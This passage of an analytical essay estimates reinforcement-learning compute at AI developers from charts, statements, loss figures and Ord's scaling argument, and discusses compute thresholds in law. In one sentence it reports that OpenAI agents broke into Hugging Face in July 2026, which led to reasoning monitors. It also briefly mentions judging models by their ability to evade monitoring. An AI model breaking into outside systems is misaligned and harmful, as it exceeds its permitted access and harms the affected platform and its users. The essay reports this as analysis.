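| 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 82% |
| 100% | 1,000% | 450% |

If OpenAI used as much RL compute on o1 as DeepSeek did on R1-Zero, o3 would have used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the recount, or 6 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's original estimate. But there is no evidence that it did. Epoch AI's forecast of RL growth starts from the tenfold jump from o1 to o3, so it also needs an absolute figure from another source.

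The unit is also uncertain. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how OpenAI measures training compute for reasoning models. If the axis is in GPU-hours, the growth in operations also depends on utilization. Operations grew by a factor of 20 if OpenAI doubled its utilization between the two models, or by a factor of five if longer rollouts halved it. The points are scores of particular versions, so the chart probably leaves out the compute of abandoned runs, but we can't tell for certain from the chart.

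Total compute can fall while RL compute grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model. This is Epoch AI's inference, not an OpenAI figure. If it is right, anyone tracking only total compute would have missed the rapid growth in RL.

### xAI's charts for Grok 3 and Grok 4

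In their conference slides, Khatri and colleagues say that RL "is becoming the new scaling frontier" for language models, citing xAI's Grok 4 announcement and Epoch AI's forecast. A developer's own chart is reasonable evidence for a claim about the direction of a trend.

To calculate RL's share of compute from a chart, a reader needs an axis that starts at zero and has a labeled unit, with pretraining and RL both measured in that unit. Two bars of equal height, one for each stage, would mean equal numbers of operations if they showed FLOP. If they showed GPU-hours, with utilization at 40% for pretraining and 8% for RL, RL would have used only a fifth as many operations as pretraining. Without a labeled unit, a reader can't tell which case applies.

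A comparison of Grok 4 with Grok 3 also depends on whether the later model's figure is cumulative. If a developer reports 10 units of RL for one release and 20 for the next, the second release added 10 units if its figure includes the first release's RL, and 20 if it doesn't.

### Amodei's remark about $1 million

In January 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote an essay that people still quote as an estimate of what RL cost at the time. In the passage, which Epoch AI reproduces, Amodei says that all companies were spending little on the RL stage, that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that they were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

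Amodei is clearly talking about RL, and the unit is clear too, but he doesn't connect either amount to a model. Epoch AI isn't sure whether the amounts are estimates for o1, o3 or R1, or only a hypothetical example. It also notes that Amodei's beliefs about other companies' models were presumably guesses informed by Anthropic's own data. DeepSeek later reported $202,000 for R1-Zero and $294,000 for all of R1's stages. Both happen to fall between Amodei's two figures, which makes his remark look well informed but doesn't make it an estimate for R1.

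"Spending" is also ambiguous. It could mean only the rental price of the GPUs in one final run, or it could include failed runs, graders, environments and the people who write tasks. Amodei describes the hundreds of millions as the industry's plan, so the figure isn't evidence that any company later spent that much on one RL run.

Epoch AI infers from the passage that RL had so far cost well below hundreds of millions of dollars, a sum it equates with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The inference about cost is a fair reading of Amodei's view, but the conversion to FLOP is doubtful.

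The conversion comes from DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which cost around $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but RL gets far fewer operations per dollar. At $2 per GPU-hour, $300 million rents 150 million H100-hours. These would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilization but only 2.7 × 10²⁵ at 5%. So a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL and stay well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP

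On December 4, 2026, McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that 10²⁶ FLOP is the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is probably why Anthropic gave a limit instead of a number for each model.

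Anthropic had earlier told the writer Ethan Mollick something similar: Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 million rents 15 million H100-hours. If all of them went to pretraining at 40% utilization, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If half went to RL at 8% utilization and the rest to pretraining at 40%, it would be 1.3 × 10²⁵. Both totals are consistent with what Anthropic told Mollick, but RL's share of the FLOP is zero in the first case and 17% in the second.

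The 2026 statement is clear about the unit, but its wording left some doubt about which training stages the figure covers. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in an article published the same day that AI research still needs huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL, even though the total for a single training run no longer determines how capable a model is. A reader could take this to mean that the total excludes RL. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that a follow-up on X confirmed that the figure includes post-training and RL, and links to a post by McCandlish. This is a second-hand report of a short reply, but it fits the ordinary meaning of training compute.

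If the total includes RL, it sets an upper limit on RL compute. A model that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total used less than that on RL, and subtracting pretraining compute lowers the limit further. But the total doesn't show how compute was split between pretraining and RL. The table shows two invented models with the same total, assuming H100s run at 40% utilization in pretraining and 10% in RL.

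| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| RL FLOP | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Total FLOP | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Total GPU-hours | 66 million | 139 million |
| RL's share of FLOP | 6% | 50% |
| RL's share of GPU-hours | 21% | 80% |

Anthropic could truthfully describe either model as below 10²⁶ FLOP, even though model B used twice as much hardware time and eight times as much RL.

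The reply also doesn't specify whether the RL compute includes generation, graders and precursor runs like R1-Zero. Numerical precision also matters for converting the limit to hardware time. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, says that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with the usual factor of two, so the same number of operations could take very different amounts of GPU time.

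A limit on single runs also reveals little about how much a company spends on RL. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization would cost about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, or 1.4% of that spending. The rest covers everything else, including experiments and serving customers. The figures Anthropic published in September on how it allocates compute don't separate out RL either.

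### Which models "most" could exclude

"Most" allows many exceptions. If Anthropic had released 12 models in 2026, five could have exceeded the limit. Each release also counts once regardless of size, so small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 help make up the majority.

The largest models are the obvious candidates for exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He expects that the models below the limit include some versions of Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8. These could be the frontier-pushing models McCandlish had in mind, since a model can push the frontier at release and be overtaken within months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* likewise considers more training compute a likely factor in the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic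 attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details private. Without a disclosure, nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether Fable 5.2 is above the limit.

Nesov first assumed that Opus had 650 billion active parameters and 120 pretraining tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule. After McCandlish's statement, he lowered these to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵. If that were right, at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would remain for RL and everything else. But he chose the new inputs partly to fit under the limit, so the remainder mostly reflects his assumptions about model size and isn't a measurement of RL compute.

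Continued training also complicates the count. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is an earlier Fable model that Anthropic trained for longer. Suppose a first run takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an extension takes another 3 × 10²⁵. Each run is below the limit, but the second model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Whether it exceeds the limit depends on whether the developer counts each run separately or all the compute used to produce the weights.

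### Why pretraining loss does not register RL

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures for pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. This is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it didn't train on, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

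Kaplan points out that the loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. Developers measure it on the base model, before RL has changed any weights, so two models built on the same base have the same loss even if one then gets a thousand times as much RL. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity either.

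机器之心 gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

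The three Claude models have almost the same loss, but their scores rise by 10.5 points. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show the same pattern with a larger gain, which also fits SemiAnalysis' account of a shared base model. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

The losses are comparable only within one company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) adds that different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also give different scores. The gap between 0.279 and 0.904 therefore does not show which company is better at pretraining. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also affect comparisons within OpenAI's series.

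The capability scores are good evidence of an important change that didn't show up in the loss, but poor evidence of how much RL compute it took. From o1 to o3, RL compute rose tenfold and the score rose by 6.5 points. From Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose by 7.6 points, which at the same rate would mean about 15 times as much RL compute. This estimate assumes that two companies get the same improvement from each tenfold increase, but Khatri and colleagues found that both the steepness and the ceiling of the curve relating performance to compute depend on the training method. Better tasks, fine-tuning data or longer answers could also have produced some of the gain.

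Readers also can't work out RL compute by estimating pretraining compute from the loss and subtracting it from a published total, because a developer can lower the loss with better data and algorithms as well as with more compute. Cotra and Denain report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but that doesn't mean its pretraining compute grew seven times faster. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for the Sonnet models to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for much of the improvement in its models, according to 机器之心.

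Developers partly choose where pretraining ends and the RL stage begins, so a statement about "the RL stage" can cover more than RL. According to 机器之心's summary, one of Kaplan's objections to a limit on pretraining loss is that a company could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. If it moved 10²⁵ FLOP of such training, its reported RL compute would rise by that amount with no additional rollouts.

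### Composer 1.5 and the number of environments

According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Cursor has said that post-training its coding agent Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model. Taken literally, this means the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute is above 100%, higher than for any of the open-weight models above except Beam.

But post-training includes fine-tuning as well as RL, and the reported statement doesn't include a unit. If Cursor was comparing GPU-hours, a ratio of 100% could be about 20% in FLOP, at the utilization rates used for the two bars above. A small base model also makes the ratio large, even if the RL run was modest by frontier standards. The comparison is good evidence that post-training can be a major part of one model's compute, but it gives no absolute figure and can't be applied to companies that pretrain much larger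 models.

Anthropic has also indicated that it runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article. The number of environments reflects how varied the tasks are, but estimating compute would also require the number of rollouts, their average length and the size of the model. A developer running 50 environments with a million rollouts in each would generate 100 times as many rollouts as one running 5,000 environments with 100 in each.

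### What each statement supports

| Statement | Firm inference | Unsupported inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chart puts o3 at ten times o1's compute | RL compute very probably grew about tenfold, in an unknown unit | A FLOP figure for either model, or a tenfold increase in total compute |
| Khatri and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 4 announcement | Researchers treat it as evidence that RL is growing | An RL share for Grok in FLOP |
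| Amodei's $0.1 million and $1 million | In January 2025, he thought RL spending was small and about to rise steeply | The cost of o1, o3 or R1, or proof that a later run cost hundreds of millions |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model | Its RL cost no more than that | How the money was split between pretraining and RL |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, reportedly including RL | RL for those models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP | That RL was a small share, or that Fable 5.2 is below the limit |
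| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining loss | The loss did not register what raised their scores | The factor by which RL compute grew |
| Composer 1.5's post-training took more compute than its base model's pretraining | Post-training was a large part of this model's compute | That RL exceeded pretraining in FLOP, or that the same is true of other companies |

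## How large the RL share has become since 2024

Like Cursor's statement about Composer 1.5, most published figures on RL's size compare one stage of training with another. They divide RL compute by the same model's pretraining compute. The result is a ratio rather than a share, so it can exceed 100%. If the ratio is r, RL's share of the two stages' combined compute is r ÷ (1 + r), so a ratio of 10% is a share of about 9%, and a ratio of 100% is a share of 50%.

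Beam's RL share depends heavily on how it is defined. Its RL stage took 7.1 million GPU-hours and its pretraining took 3.2 million. Reflection doesn't report utilization for RL, so the FLOP columns are based on an assumed utilization of 5% or 2%.

| Denominator | GPU-hours | FLOP, with RL at 5% utilization | FLOP, with RL at 2% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 218% | 86% | 34% |
| Pretraining and RL | 69% | 46% | 25% |

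RL's share of spending equals its share of GPU-hours if both stages use the same chips at the same price. If a developer generates rollouts on older, cheaper chips, RL's share of spending will be lower than its share of GPU-hours.

RL's share can also be measured against all of a company's research compute. If Beam's two final stages made up a tenth of Reflection's research compute, roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2024, Beam's RL stage would be 7% of the research GPU-hours. This method understates RL's share unless the numerator also includes RL experiments.

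### From late 2024 to late 2026

The evidence comes in three grades. A figure is *disclosed* if the developer published the ratio or both quantities in it, *reconstructed* if outsiders had to estimate one of those quantities from published settings, and *inferred* if it is based on a chart, a benchmark result or an analyst's estimate.

No firm figure exists for any leading closed model, so the series uses inferred figures for all of them. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI used less than 10% as much compute on o1's reasoning training as on pretraining GPT-4o. In his November 2025 paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord read xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 as suggesting that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but hadn't quite reached it.

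Lambert reproduces the newest estimate, a SemiAnalysis chart of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divided their company-wide compute. Pretraining's share fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates.

| Date | Model or companies | RL compute | Compared with | Evidence |
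|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1 | Under 10% | GPT-4o's pretraining, FLOP | Inferred |
| January 2025 | R1-Zero | 3.8% | V3's pretraining, GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| January 2025 | R1-Zero | 0.6% | V3's pretraining, FLOP | Reconstructed |
| Mid-2025 | MiniMax-M1 | 2–13% | Continued pretraining, FLOP | Reconstructed |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 100% | Pretraining, unit unknown | Inferred |
| Late 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Pretraining "cost" | Disclosed |
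| Late 2025 | Olmo 3.1 Think | 11% | Base model's training, GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| By May 2026 | Composer 1.5 (all post-training) | Over 100% | Base model's pretraining, unit unknown | Disclosed, reported second-hand |
| 2026 | Beam | 218% | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Beam | 86% at 5% utilization | Pretraining, FLOP | Reconstructed |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI (all post-training) | 55% | All company compute, unit unknown | Inferred |

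The disclosed ratios of RL to pretraining GPU-hours rise from 3.8% for R1-Zero to 218% for Beam, with one of 11% in between. Each comes from a different developer, so they don't show how any one developer's ratio grew, but R1-Zero and Beam are still fairly comparable. Pretraining took 2.7 million H800-hours for V3, R1-Zero's base model, and 3.2 million GB300-hours for Beam, so Beam's high ratio isn't due to a small pretraining run. Beam's RL used 70 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, on chips more than twice as fast.

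The change also went further at some companies than at others. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training on one base model, but says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google also gained a lot from larger pretraining runs. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports a 20-fold increase in RL for Composer 1.5, with no change to the base model.

### What the company-wide estimate covers

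The 55% figure is the most striking in the series and one of the hardest to interpret. It includes fine-tuning and presumably experiments, and it covers two companies together, so it can't be the RL share of Fable 5.2 or any other single model.

The chart is at least plausible as an account of where the hardware went. It leaves 38% of late-2026 compute for everything except training, presumably mostly serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, so inference was 40% of the two combined. Downing reported that it was less than a third in the first half of 2026. But these figures only check the split between R&D and serving, and they would be the same even if R&D had been mostly pretraining.

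Spending on pretraining can grow even as its share falls. Josh You estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, total spending grew by a factor of 20 to 45 over those 11 quarters. If the chart shows shares of spending, spending on pretraining rose by a factor of two to five, and spending on post-training by a factor of roughly 230 to 500.

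Lambert suggests several reasons why RL at these companies uses more compute than one would expect from smaller runs, including long tasks and model graders. Monitoring is a newer reason. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI afterwards said that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If generation takes 80% of an RL run's hardware and the developer monitors all of it, monitoring adds 16% to the run's GPU-hours. The monitor is a model that reads rollouts, so one can count its operations in the same way as a judge's.

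### Epoch AI's forecast

RL compute rose tenfold in the four months from o1 to o3. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if it kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". Those runs used over 10²⁶ FLOP at the time, and their compute was growing about fourfold a year. Once RL reached that scale, a developer could expand it only by increasing total training compute, so RL compute would also slow to growing about fourfold a year.

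The date when RL compute catches up with the largest training runs depends on how much compute RL started with. Suppose RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months from January 2025, while the largest runs grew fourfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting from Epoch AI's original estimate for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, RL catches up after 8 to 15 months. Starting from the recount of 1.9 × 10²² FLOP for R1-Zero, it takes 13 to 25 months, which puts the date between February 2026 and February 2027. The error in the R1 estimate therefore made the date look 5 to 10 months earlier than it would have been for DeepSeek. OpenAI may have been well ahead of DeepSeek, so its date could be earlier.

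There is weak evidence that the fast growth continued for a while. Ord points out that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. If the first gap came from a tenfold increase in RL, the second could have too, and GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3. However, better tasks or a better algorithm would also let a model reach the same score with fewer tokens.

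RL compute for the open-weight models grew more slowly than tenfold every five months, or about 250-fold a year. Beam's RL hardware could perform about 160 times as much arithmetic as R1-Zero's, and Reflection trained Beam at least a year after R1-Zero.

Whether RL has converged with "total training compute" depends on whether the total is for the same model or for the frontier. If Beam's RL ran at 5% utilization, it used around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as Beam's pretraining but far below the 10²⁶ in the forecast. Grok 4's chart also appears to compare RL with the same model's pretraining. In Epoch AI's scenario, the frontier would have reached around 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, reportedly including RL, so their RL can't have reached that scale, though the RL of the other Claude models may have.

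The forecast was right that RL would stop being a small addition to pretraining, and it may have been right about the timing at xAI, but the absolute scale of RL compute is still unconfirmed.

The predicted slowdown has better support, mostly from arithmetic. If post-training already takes 55% of a company's compute, displacing all other work would increase it only 1.8-fold. Ten times as much post-training, with everything else unchanged, would require six times as much compute overall. At You's estimate of three- to fourfold annual growth, that takes 15 to 20 months, compared with the four months between o1 and o3. Epoch AI also expects OpenAI to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Cheaper chips or higher utilization would shorten the wait somewhat. Nobody outside these companies has a series of RL totals that could show whether growth has slowed to fourfold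 a year.

### Ord's case against scaling RL

Ord argues that scaling up RL brought large gains for little added compute only because RL started from such a small base. His data come mainly from two OpenAI charts that plot scores on AIME, a math competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale.

The launch chart for o1 plots scores against RL compute in one panel and against inference compute, which the finished model uses to work on each problem, in the other. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rises from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL compute, it rises only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line is about half as steep, Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take twice as many powers of ten, or 10,000 times as much compute.

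The o3 chart covers a longer range, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four powers of ten in RL compute, from the first versions of o1 to the final o3. Taken exactly, the charts imply that a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times as much RL compute on this chart and about 4,300 times as much on the other. The 10,000-fold figure for that gain is rounded, but the basic comparison holds.

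Ord compares RL with pretraining by using estimates from Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). Both estimated that it takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute to match the improvement from 100 times as much training compute. If RL needs twice as many powers of ten as inference, the same improvement takes 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, so another step of that size through RL would require this million-fold increase.

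What makes this impractical is how the total grows. If RL is a fraction r of pretraining, ten times as much RL multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r):

| RL relative to pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

Ord estimates that by November 2025 companies had increased RL about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by nearly a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that such an increase would require replacing every GPU with five data centers of that size and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps from 10 or 100 times as much RL, and then "the end of the line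 for cheap RL-scaling".

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes RL's inefficiency to how little information the model has to learn from. In pretraining, each token carries up to 16 bits, or about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, a whole rollout carries at most 1 bit, and only if the policy succeeds half the time. At a 95% success rate, it carries 0.29 bits. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens gives at most 0.000001.

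Ord calls these upper limits. A model may not absorb everything in its pretraining text, and much of that text is of little use, whereas information about whether it succeeded at a task is nearly always useful. Graders that award partial credit can also provide more than one bit.

### A shifted curve or a flatter one?

Critics replied that low information per FLOP can't explain the slope. Suppose a score follows a + b log C, where C is compute, and RL gets only 1/k as much information from each operation. The score becomes

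a + b log(C/k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

A constant 10,000-fold loss of efficiency shifts the curve four powers of ten to the right but leaves its slope at b. The curve would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

Ord accepted this. He said he had meant a looser connection between two signs of inefficiency, and suggested that longer rollouts could explain part of the slope. R1-Zero's rollouts grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over the first 8,000 steps. When length grows in proportion to steps, total tokens grow with the square of the steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope against compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length.

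That explains why RL would need twice as many powers of ten as pretraining, but Ord estimates three times as many. The critic who raised the objection guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, partly because developers had so far increased compute faster than they had improved their tasks. On the critic's guess, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 1,000,000 times as much on Ord's estimate.

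Another objection is that RL and inference aren't substitutes. A model with no reasoning training wouldn't match Grok 4 just by thinking 100 times as long, because RL raises the level at which more thinking stops helping. Ord agrees and considers this the main benefit of RL. In his comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.6 Sonnet, RL improved the score somewhat at equal reasoning length, but reasoning about 30 times as long improved it more. He argues that the developer then has to pay for the RL once and for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Critics answer that longer tasks are worth more to customers, but Ord thinks most consumers would pay at most about ten times what they pay now.

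A developer may put most of its compute into RL even when pretraining would improve general benchmarks more efficiently, because some skills, such as working for hours with particular software, are hard to learn from existing text at any scale. The SemiAnalysis estimate for late 2026 seems to fit this pattern.

Ord's general conclusion, that RL gets much more expensive once it rivals pretraining, seems right and doesn't depend on the exact slope. The million-fold figure is much less certain because it combines estimates from different kinds of models, and its slope for RL comes from one company's results on one competition. Khatri and colleagues also found that a better training method can raise the performance ceiling, which can't be predicted by extrapolating an old curve.

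### Why a small share can bring a large gain

The first jump from a standard model to a reasoning model brought a very large performance gain for the compute it used. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 at its high reasoning setting in an analysis of compute-based policy written with authors from Google DeepMind. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. If the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, spending the same amount on more pretraining would have changed very little. This is because a 10% increase is only about 2% of a GPT generation, on a logarithmic scale where each generation takes 100 times as much compute as the last.

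R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 10% to 71% in 8,000 RL steps. Epoch AI described the RL as using a fifth as much compute as pretraining, but by the recount it used about 0.6% as much. R1-Zero is therefore an even stronger example of a large gain from little RL compute than Epoch AI realized.

This fits Ord's argument better than it seems to. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, the gain from one more FLOP is the slope divided by the compute already used. Take Ord's estimate that RL's slope is a third of pretraining's. When RL is 1% of pretraining, an extra FLOP of RL still brings about 33 times as much improvement as an extra FLOP of pretraining. The two are equal when RL reaches a third of pretraining, and at parity RL brings only a third as much. RL can therefore be a remarkable deal in 2024 and a mediocre one two years later without any change in the slope. (The logarithm can't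 hold all the way down to zero compute, or near a ceiling, so this is only a rough guide.)

Much of a reasoning model's ability also comes from pretraining. RL reinforces attempts that succeed, so the model must already succeed occasionally, and Epoch AI notes that reasoning training depends on a strong base model. Part of o1's gain came from longer reasoning at inference, which uses compute on every question but none in training.

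The benchmark gains may overstate the model's general improvement, because developers choose math and coding for RL and then measure progress in the same subjects. Ord suspects that because RL provides so little information, its gains will lack breadth, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that larger pretraining runs used to produce. Benchmark scores in the trained subjects can't test this hypothesis.

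### One training total as a proxy for capability

Laws that set a compute threshold usually add pretraining and post-training compute together and count every FLOP equally. This worked tolerably when pretraining was nearly all of the total, but it works badly when a small RL stage makes a model much more capable. R1-Zero's RL turned a base model into a strong reasoner while adding only 0.6% to V3's total compute, too little to register under any threshold.

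Epoch AI expected total training compute to become a steadily worse proxy as RL grew, provided that RL kept its high return per FLOP at larger scales. Ord's slope suggests that RL would not keep that return. When pretraining and RL bring similar returns per FLOP, the total is less misleading about the effect of additional compute, but it still doesn't show how a developer divided earlier compute between them. It is hard to tell from Anthropic's models which effect has been stronger. Sam McCandlish says that models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, but according to IT之家, he credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and doesn't single out RL.

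Other compute may be missing from the total. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic text used to train Microsoft's original Phi-4 took about a quarter of the model's pretraining compute budget. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such text, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Tools and software around a finished model add capability without adding training compute.

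McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some capable models and that relying on it alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. He expects this would affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic considers its training more efficient. A lower threshold would cover more models, but how RL compute is counted would matter more. Beam's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its total passes 10²⁵ only if RL ran above about 12% utilization, and at 5% it stays well below. A regulator would need Reflection's logs to determine whether Beam exceeds the threshold.

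Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that limiting pretraining alone could push developers toward more RL and add alignment risks. Anthropic instead proposes judging finished models by their capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and their contribution to building their successors, and having outside evaluators check the results.

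Epoch AI still considers compute totals useful because developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that use the most compute. A compute threshold could therefore help regulators decide which models to examine, and tests would then measure how capable those models are.
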